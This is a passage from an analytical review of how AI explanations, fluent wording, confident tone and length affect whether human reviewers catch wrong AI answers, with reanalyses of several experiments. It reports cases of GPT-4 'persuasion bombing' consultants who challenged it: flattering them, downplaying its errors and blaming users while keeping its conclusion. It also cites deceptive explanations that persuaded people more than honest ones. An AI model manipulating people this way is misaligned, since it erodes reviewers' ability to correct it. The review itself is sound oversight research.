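| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
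| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The rates for wrong answers can be checked against two other figures in the paper. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong,

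$$\text{acceptance of wrong answers} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

This gives 53% with the answer alone, 58% with a supporting explanation, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary and 47% with arguments for and against. The small differences from the table don't affect the conclusions.

People accepted 58% of wrong answers that came with a supporting explanation and 54% of wrong answers that had none. The explanations therefore raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for correct answers.

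In Palod and colleagues' study, every group shown an explanation had a higher *d′*, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, than the group shown only the answer. The group shown the reasoning trace had the highest. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations, which argue for and against the answer, improve people's ability to tell right from wrong. People shown a summary of the trace also accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the researchers say this happened only with the two-sided explanation.

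People who saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against, were about as ready to accept an answer as those who saw no explanation. Those who saw a supporting explanation or a full trace became much readier to accept any answer. The two-sided group's better ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones therefore helped them reject wrong answers as well as accept correct ones, which is an advantage for reviewers whose job is to stop errors.

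The researchers' claim about *false trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, has a similar problem. They say traces and supporting explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. But false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the others. The researchers attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That may be right, but it means the explanations helped somewhat.

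These differences could all be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two values of *d′* is about 0.25, even before allowing for each person having made several of the judgments. The largest difference in the table, between 0.16 and 0.57, is less than twice that. The data are consistent with explanations helping people a little or not at all. Discrimination was poor in every group. Even in the best groups, people judged only about 60% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

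### Explanations that felt helpful

The same experiment also suggests how a poor argument gets accepted. After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the supporting explanations as helpful 83.0% of the time and the reasoning traces only 56.5% of the time. But a different model wrote the supporting explanations after R1 had already answered, so if helpfulness means insight into the model, participants should have rated the reasoning traces higher.

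The published percentages for the reasoning trace are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Trace rated | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and 22% when they didn't. But they found it helpful for 51 of the 100 wrong answers and 62 of the 100 correct ones, so finding the trace helpful was only a weak sign that the answer was right.

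The cause is uncertain because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong might have called the trace unhelpful for that reason. Either way, asking reviewers whether explanations are useful would be a poor way to evaluate them. A developer who followed these ratings would choose the one-sided supporting explanation, which had the highest acceptance of wrong answers.

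### A preregistered study with mostly null results

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive explanations do more damage. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and made a prediction. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the others whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

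A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete, so people couldn't skip it entirely. After some practice, each person made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether they had been right.

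The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but found no significant effect (p = 0.44). They also expected persuasive explanations to weaken the link between how confident people were and how often they were right, but found no good evidence of that.

The explanations affected reliance (p = 0.03), but not as predicted. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase for the persuasive style was only marginally significant, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because its exaggerated and manipulative language put people off. Having an explanation seemed to matter more than how persuasive it was.

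People can follow an AI more often without a measurable change in their accuracy. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often in every kind of case, they make 3.5 more correct decisions where the AI is right and 1.5 fewer where it is wrong. The net gain is two in 100, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance would have to rise more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. The null result for accuracy is therefore compatible with either a small benefit or a reduced ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

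Marusich and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. This pattern would be expected if the explanations persuaded people without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance and present it as exploratory, so another study needs to confirm the result.

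In another exploratory result, about 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction and 31% when they also saw a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, which brought no detectable benefit.

In this study, GPT-4o always defended the prediction it had actually made. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This suggests that explanations can persuade without good support, and that a model free to invent its support may be more convincing than one that has to stick to the facts.

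### Challenging the model in conversation

In all three experiments, people read an explanation but could not ask questions about it. Many professionals now use systems they can question, and a natural way to check a doubtful recommendation is to ask the system to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of what happens when users do this. The researchers gave 72 Boston Consulting Group employees a business problem about a fictitious company that owned several clothing brands. The consultants used GPT-4 to help decide which brand the company should invest in, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

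When consultants questioned a suggestion, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and other material to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency but kept the original conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. One type of reply contained an apology for an error but described it as minor, and another blamed the consultant for not supplying the data.

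The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and argue that it undermines human oversight. One of them, Steven Randazzo, says people end up convinced or worn down. The conversation logs are good evidence of how GPT-4 replied but weaker evidence of what the consultants believed afterwards, since a consultant may read four paragraphs of reassurance and still choose another brand. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond to challenges differently.

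Even so, the study shows a weakness in this way of checking. A pharmacist who doubts that a kidney test is recent can open the patient's record and see last week's result. If she asks the AI instead, it may produce another confident paragraph about kidney function, which adds no independent support. A model that gives way whenever someone objects would be no better, because it would abandon sound recommendations as readily as unsound ones. In both cases, reviewers can learn little about whether the recommendation was right from how the model responds to a challenge.

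### Tasks where explanations helped

Some studies have found that explanations improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations led to better choices in a mushroom-picking task. They take this as a sign that results may depend on the task, since older rule-based and feature-based explanations typically don't improve performance. Mushroom picking may suit explanations unusually well because people can check the stated reason themselves, for example by looking at the gills when an AI says a mushroom is poisonous because its gills are white.

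*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reached the mixed result stated in its title. Palod and colleagues cite it for its two-sided explanations. A person who checks claims with such a model could do better on average and still be misled by its most plausible errors. Whether the average improvement matters more than those errors depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

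People can also find an explanation convincing without it changing their decision. Martens and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Marusich and colleagues, used language models to turn technical explanations of an AI's predictions into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the technical versions in at least 90% of cases, and generally understood the AI's reasoning much better. But the stories did not affect whether users agreed with the AI. A study that measures only how convincing an explanation seems may overstate its influence on decisions.

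Reliance also depends on what a response contains. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did inconsistencies in the explanation. This fits the distinction between support and persuasion. A source lets readers check the answer elsewhere, and they can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject.

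### Who defers, and when

The ability to check the answer seems to matter most. Before showing participants the AI's answer to each problem, Palod and colleagues asked them how well they thought they could solve it. The table shows what share of the AI's answers participants judged correctly, grouped by their response.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
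|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Supporting explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, while everyone else did better with one. An explanation may partly substitute for knowledge and distract those who already have it. However, the first column may rest on few judgments, since few people can have known the answers to problems this hard, and percentages such as 61.5% and 76.9% would fit as few as 13 judgments. Those who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway.

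Expertise should help for the same reason, but the evidence is mixed. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Lane and colleagues found little difference between experts and students. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, a bare recommendation lowered the experts' pass rate by 12 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 27. For the students, the figures were 23 and 34. The rationale added about 14 points for the experts and 11 for the students. The experts may have resisted the bare recommendation somewhat better than the students did, but they showed no sign of resisting the rationale.

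Students and experts differed clearly only when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave a rationale, which raised the students' pass rate by 16 points and the experts' by only 3. The type of expertise may also matter. A radiologist's experience is directly relevant to reading a mammogram, whereas sponsoring MIT Solve was enough to count as an expert there.

People in Palod and colleagues' experiment earned money for correct judgments and still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Paying people to be right can make them read more carefully, but it can't give them physics knowledge they lack. Lane and colleagues' screeners received a fixed payment or course credit, and Marusich and colleagues' participants received a flat $5. None of the three experiments compared different incentives, so they can't show how much a bonus would reduce deference in a task where checking is possible.

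Lane and colleagues also report that screeners who engaged more deeply with a proposal, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected the proposal on factual grounds and gave a rationale. This misreads the regression. Without AI, more clicking went with a lower chance of passing these proposals (a coefficient of −0.394). With rationales, the coefficient was 0.285 higher, at −0.109. The link was weaker, but screeners who clicked more were still slightly more likely to reject the proposal, as GPT-4 recommended. Clicks are also a crude measure of thought, since a person may click around because the case is confusing.

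For each extra point of trust in AI that screeners reported, the effect of GPT-4's recommendation to pass a proposal was 4 to 5 percentage points larger. Screeners who reported more trust also deferred more to rejections on factual grounds that came without rationales, but trust made no detectable difference to how screeners responded to rejections with rationales. Perhaps a written argument can persuade people who would have dismissed an AI's verdict without one. The study made many comparisons, though, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

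Researchers can separate people's attitude to AI from the effect of an argument by keeping the advice the same and changing only its apparent source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with education experts. The experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which the researchers labelled as coming from a human or an AI. An expert who dislikes overruling anybody would leave the error in place under both labels, but one who defers only to AI would correct the human's score more often. Varying the direction of the error also helps to distinguish deference from leniency, because a lenient expert will readily raise a score that is too low but may leave one that is too high.

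## Why easy-to-read statements seem true

Reviewers may also respond to how a recommendation reads, whoever they think wrote it. Psychologists explain this with *processing fluency*, which *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines as the subjective experience of ease in processing something. This ease depends on the reader's familiarity with the subject as well as the wording, so a well-written paragraph about an unfamiliar drug can be harder to process than a clumsy note about a familiar one.

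Several other properties are easy to confuse with these two. The table changes one at a time in the same recommendation.

| What changes | The recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting version) | "Kidney function is low. Halve the dose." |
| Fluent wording | "Function of kidney low is. Dose to halve." |
| Familiarity | The starting version, which the pharmacist has already read this morning |
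| Assertiveness | "Kidney function may be low. Consider halving the dose." |
| Length | "Kidney function is low. Halve the dose. The kidneys are working poorly, so give half as much." |
| Formatting | The starting version as two bullet points, with "low" and "halve" in bold |
| Legibility | The starting version in pale grey type |

Processing fluency has no row because a writer can't edit it directly. Using pale type comes closest to changing only how easy a statement is to read, since the words and layout stay the same. Assertiveness is the hardest to isolate because changing it also changes the claim. "May be low" is a weaker claim than "is low", so a pharmacist could have good reason to treat them differently.

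### From ease to truth

The proposed mechanism has three steps. First, something makes a statement easy to take in. Reber and Unkelbach list repetition, familiar structure, strong contrast with the background, rhyme and coherence. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, add readable handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. Second, the reader feels the ease but can't tell where it came from. Third, the reader treats the feeling as information about whatever they are judging, so if they are judging whether a statement is true, ease makes it seem truer. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note that people also like things better when they are easy to perceive.

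The third step can fail if the reader notices another cause. People tend to assume that a city they recognise is large, but not Chernobyl, because they know why they have heard of it. Ease also seems to matter more when it is unexpected. Whittlesea and Williams showed people real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, then asked which items they had seen before. Among the new items, people most often falsely recognised those like HENSION, although real words were easier to read. Readers expect real words to be easy, so they don't look for a reason why they are.

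Readers also seem to learn whether ease is a sign of truth. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, people first read statements that they knew to be true or false, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". Some participants saw the true statements in high contrast and the false ones in low contrast. They later judged unfamiliar statements to be true more often when these were easy to read. For other participants, Unkelbach reversed the pairing, and they later believed the hard-to-read statements more. The reversal carried over to statements that were easy to read because they had been repeated. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that the usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when people trained with repetition than with color contrast.

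There are other explanations. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) point out that easy reading is also pleasant, so readers might believe easy statements partly because they like them. Elangovan and colleagues attribute people's tendency to confuse fluency with truthfulness to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of individual qualities. A reviewer impressed by a fluent paragraph might then rate its accuracy highly without considering how easy it was to read.

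### Legibility, rhyme and repetition

In the best-known test of legibility, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the less visible statements true at about the rate expected by chance and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small, with the averages differing by about 0.13 standard deviations (*d* ≈ 0.13).

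The color contrast of the text has no bearing on whether a statement about geography is true, so the experiment shows that ease of reading can influence belief even when it carries no information. A study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh is more relevant to prose style because it changed the words. People thought an aphorism was more likely to be true when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it didn't ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly").

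Researchers have studied repetition far more. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues had people rate 40 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), then rate another 40 in a later session. Half of the second set repeated statements from the first, and people rated these as more likely to be true than the new ones. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. It can persist even when people are warned which statements are false. Begg and colleagues told people that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. People later judged the statements they had heard in the "false" voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard.

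*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the early studies and measured the effect in two ways. Across 51 studies, the effect was about 0.39 when a person's ratings of the same statement were compared before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when repeated statements were compared with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the newest meta-analysis and covers 182 studies and 31,184 people. Small studies with null or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correction for this, the estimated effect was 0.37 (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

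Repetition has roughly three times the effect that legibility had in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. This may be partly because repetition does more than make reading easier. Ye and colleagues describe a *referential* account, in which repetition also strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* likewise reports both faster reading of repeated items and a separate bias toward answering "true". The repetition effect of 0.37 is therefore not a sound estimate of how good prose affects a reader who sees a recommendation once.

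### Hard-to-read type does not improve reasoning

If ease encourages people to accept a statement, difficulty might make them think harder. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Alter and colleagues proposed that the students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems.

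Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among more than 7,300 people, the average was 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The confidence interval ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the difficult font to 0.05 more, so even a small benefit is unlikely. The difficult font didn't help people with high cognitive ability either.

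The original result came entirely from the widget problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and 4 of 20 solved in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half the students given the normal font had also solved it, the experiment's p-value would have been 0.36. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit from difficult fonts across a wider range of problems.

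This failure undermines the claim that difficulty triggers careful reasoning. People took slightly longer with the difficult font, 53 seconds compared with 50, but they may have spent the extra time deciphering letters. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect pharmacists to catch more errors if it displays recommendations in a hard-to-read font.

Meyer and colleagues didn't test whether ease makes statements seem true, which is a separate claim about belief in statements whose truth the reader doesn't know. But they cite a finding by Thompson and colleagues that fits poorly with it. People who read problems in a difficult font were no less confident in their answers, though they should have been if they had mistaken trouble with the font for trouble with the problem. Readers may attribute ease or difficulty of reading to the content less readily than the theory implies.

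There is also some doubt about whether difficult fonts help people remember what they read. Meyer and colleagues thought they probably did, but Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, found no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to aid memory.

### The argument that wording biases review

The worry about AI recommendations rests on a short argument:

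1. Readers treat ease as a sign that a statement is true.
2. A language model can make a recommendation easy to read however weak its support.
3. Which recommendations reviewers accept will therefore depend partly on wording.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from trivia, chosen because participants are unlikely to know the answers, whereas reviewers often know something about the subject and can look at the record. According to Ye and colleagues, the repetition effect persists when people have relevant knowledge or earn money for accuracy, although it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements. Researchers still dispute how knowledge and ease combine. An influential model by Fazio and colleagues gives priority to ease, but *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two new experiments that favor a model in which people consult their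 knowledge first. If that is right, ease should matter mainly when reviewers have no better basis for judging a statement.

As a rough illustration, suppose a pharmacist accepts 70% of sound recommendations and 30% of unsound ones when they are plainly worded. If polished wording raised her impressions by 0.13 standard deviations, as legibility did for statements about cities, she would accept 74% of the sound ones and 35% of the unsound ones. With a shift of 0.37, the figures would be 81% and 44%. Effects on trivia may not carry over to prescriptions, but shifts of this size would be a moderate bias, and she would still reject most unsound recommendations.

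The second premise is largely right about wording, but wording isn't the only thing that makes a statement easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach think it plausible that false statements feel harder to process because they fit less well with what the reader remembers, though they knew of no evidence for this. A pharmacist who saw a patient's normal kidney test last week may well find "kidney function is low" harder to process, however well the sentence is written. If so, expertise gives some protection that a model can't remove by writing better. Polished text can also be long, and three well-written paragraphs may take more effort to read than a terse note.

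Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on some statements being easier to read than others. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which ease had an especially strong effect on judged truth when easy statements followed a run of moderately easy ones. If all of a system's recommendations read equally well, ease can't lead a reviewer to prefer one over another. It might raise acceptance of all of them, or reviewers might get used to it and stop responding to it. The bias should be clearer in a preference test between a fluent model and a clumsy one, or in a pharmacy where pharmacists compare the AI's polished advice with hurried notes from colleagues.

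### When ease is a reasonable cue

The best objection is that readers may be right to use ease. Reber and Unkelbach make the case with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{easy}) = \frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{easy} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to read. The formula then reduces to *P*(true). If most of the statements people encounter are true, most of the easy ones are too, so believing the easy ones is right more often than not.

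If most of the statements people read are true, they have reason to believe what they read by default, but not to believe an easy statement more than a hard one. Suppose 90% of the statements someone reads are true and ease is unrelated to truth. Then 90% of the hard statements are true, just like the easy ones. Ease is a reason for greater belief only if true statements are easy to read more often than false ones.

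Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to expect that easy-to-read statements are more likely to be true. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one, which would make it easier to read. In a calculation they credit to a peer reviewer, only one in 1,000 possible statements is true, but a third of the true statements are easy to read, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has a 25% chance of being true, up from 0.1%. The increase is this large because the calculation makes true statements about 333 times as likely to be easy as false ones.

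People also adjust to how many of the statements they see are false. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* describes a preregistered experiment with 4,947 people in which repetition increased belief much less when most of the statements were false. A majority of people in that condition showed no truth effect.

A clear recommendation is also easier to check, and a nurse is less likely to misread a dose in it. It is therefore reasonable for a reviewer to give a higher score for clarity if the score measures usefulness rather than accuracy.

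Clear wording stops being a useful sign that a recommendation is sound when it no longer depends on the writer's knowledge. Suppose human colleagues write 100 recommendations, 80 of them sound, and write clearly in 80% of the sound cases but only 40% of the unsound ones. Of their 72 clear recommendations, 64 are sound (89%), compared with 57% of the unclear ones. Now suppose an AI also gets 80 of 100 right but writes all of them clearly. Only 80% of its clear recommendations are sound. A pharmacist who judges the AI's recommendations by her experience with colleagues will expect about 11 errors in every 100 clear ones, when there are actually 20.

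Unkelbach's participants learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood, but they learned it from statements whose truth they already knew. A pharmacist could also learn to ignore an AI's style, but pharmacists often never find out whether a recommendation they approved was right, so they have little chance to notice when ease of reading no longer signals truth.

### Speed and apparent confidence

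Readers can also infer how confident a system is from how it behaves. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched another person or a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it had seemed from 0 to 100. The person and the robot followed the same rules for accuracy and speed, so any difference in the ratings came from whether the decision-maker was labelled a person or a robot.

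Participants inferred more confidence when the choice was faster and, if the choice was correct, when the pattern was easier to see. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7. The gap was smaller when the question was which of two countries had more people (63.2 for an algorithm and 59.1 for a person), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Prior beliefs were part of the cause. After watching one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another 54%, people thought the first was more confident even when the two performed equally well.

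In these experiments, "ease" means how easy the task looked, not how easy a text was to read, and none of them varied the wording. They suggest that a quick reply from an AI may seem confident even before people consider its phrasing.

It is less certain whether this makes people follow the advice. In the fifth experiment, participants could change their choice after seeing advice, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they did so more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. But if the averages from their statistical model are log-odds of switching, participants switched 87% of the time for the algorithm and 61% for the person, which is inconsistent with the overall rate of 29.5%. If the averages are instead log-odds of keeping the first choice, they fit the overall rate, but then participants switched more often for the person. The raw data are public, so someone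 could check which reading is right.

Speed doesn't always have the same effect either. Mercier (2026) found that people predicted another person's arithmetic performance quite accurately but didn't seem to consider how long that person had taken. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. A fast answer may therefore look confident but poorly considered, so an experiment on wording should keep response times equal.

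## How wording changes evaluations of AI output

A fair test of how wording changes evaluations of AI output needs two versions that make the same claims with the same support and differ in one property of the writing. Few studies fully meet this standard. Psychologists can make a trivia statement harder to read without changing what it claims, but this is more difficult with AI output. If a researcher asks a language model to rewrite a dose recommendation in a more confident tone, the model may drop a warning about dialysis, and a pharmacist who judges the two versions differently may be responding to the missing warning.

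### Assertive and complex wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive and complex AI text was. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In most cases they also gave the model one of four hidden style instructions: to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use short words, as if writing for a child; or to use technical terms, as if it were an expert.

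This produced 1,500 outputs. Different groups of crowd workers marked errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex the text was. The ratings showed that the instructions worked, although raters also found the simple outputs less assertive. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

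The table shows how many outputs each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals. The last column is the crowd's rate divided by the researchers' rate.

| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
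| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

In every style, crowd workers marked fewer outputs as wrong than the researchers did, and the gap was far wider for authoritative text than for cautious text. The workers' labels made the authoritative outputs appear the most accurate and the cautious ones the least accurate, but the researchers found the opposite. A developer who used those labels to choose the most accurate tone would have chosen the one with the most factual errors.

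Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex outputs, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 wrong outputs out of 48 in the cautious style and 14 out of 57 in the authoritative style. With samples this small, the true error rates are uncertain. The crowd found a lower error rate than the researchers did, by 5.4 percentage points for cautious text and 22.3 for authoritative text, but the difference between those two gaps is only a little over twice its standard error. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

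The content also varied. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and if the models mainly refused the harder requests, the requests they answered were easier. These changes could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious text, but they don't so easily explain why the crowd found more.

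Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Crowd workers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. Workers with so little time have to choose which claims to look up, and they may start where the tone is cautious. The effect might be much smaller among experts with an hour for each text.

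Another result suggests that crowd workers' overall impressions affected their factual judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a reply that the model had written for a different request. These replies were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet workers marked them as factually wrong more often.

### Confident tone and flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, kept the content much more constant. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, in which an AI judged whether someone's behavior was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote a step-by-step argument for each verdict. The researchers left some arguments intact and introduced one error into each of the others by omitting a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

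The researchers then changed the tone by swapping individual words, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "clear" in confident ones. Each of the 800 participants saw one argument and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system to make similar judgments.

The researchers planted the errors, so there is a reference answer for whether an argument contains one, while people may reasonably disagree about the moral verdicts. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of arguments with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step, compared with 15.5% of intact arguments. The reference answer is weakest for missing steps, because a reader may think the step was too obvious to state.

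| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny. Tone had a statistically significant effect on error reports but no detectable effect on agreement or trust. The 9.9-point gap between the hedged and confident versions is about twice its standard error. The gap between the neutral and confident versions is smaller and, taken alone, could be due to chance.

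The error reports in the table seem to include reports on intact arguments. The average reporting rate is about 58% across the three kinds of flawed argument and about 48% when intact arguments are included, and only the second figure is close to the rates in the table. Fewer reports could therefore mean that people found fewer real errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both. In signal detection terms, a confident tone may have changed how readily people call something an error without affecting how well they recognise one. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, so a drop in false alarms probably doesn't explain all of it.

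People who reported an error in a flawed argument rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average, compared with 4.08 for those who didn't. This is only a correlation, because people who already disagreed with a verdict had more reason to look for mistakes. Everyone also had to say whether there was an error before giving their opinion of the verdict, which probably made them more suspicious than an ordinary reader.

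Missing steps may be the biggest practical problem, because readers had the most trouble with them and AI models made this kind of error most often. When Park and colleagues collected arguments from six models without planting errors, missing steps had a share of roughly 56% to 68%. The researchers describe this as a share of all the arguments, but it is more likely a share of the faulty ones, because they report an overall error rate of 23% for one of the models, GPT-5.2.

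Most of these participants were not experts in what they judged. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment on professionals. Two groups see the same AI analysis, containing the same logical error, but one group's version is highly fluent and the other's is less fluent. Any difference in how often the experts find the error should therefore come from the wording. This is close to an ideal test for a hospital or a bank. But the published abstract lists only expected contributions and gives no sample size or results, so it can't yet show whether expertise protects reviewers from fluent wording.

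### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how length affects people's judgments of AI answers. They showed people a question, an AI's answer and an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 179 participants in the main test each judged 40 answers. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others judged answers from a GPT-4o model to trivia questions.

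The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third version had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. Different participants saw the same question with explanations of different lengths, so harder questions couldn't end up mainly with one length.

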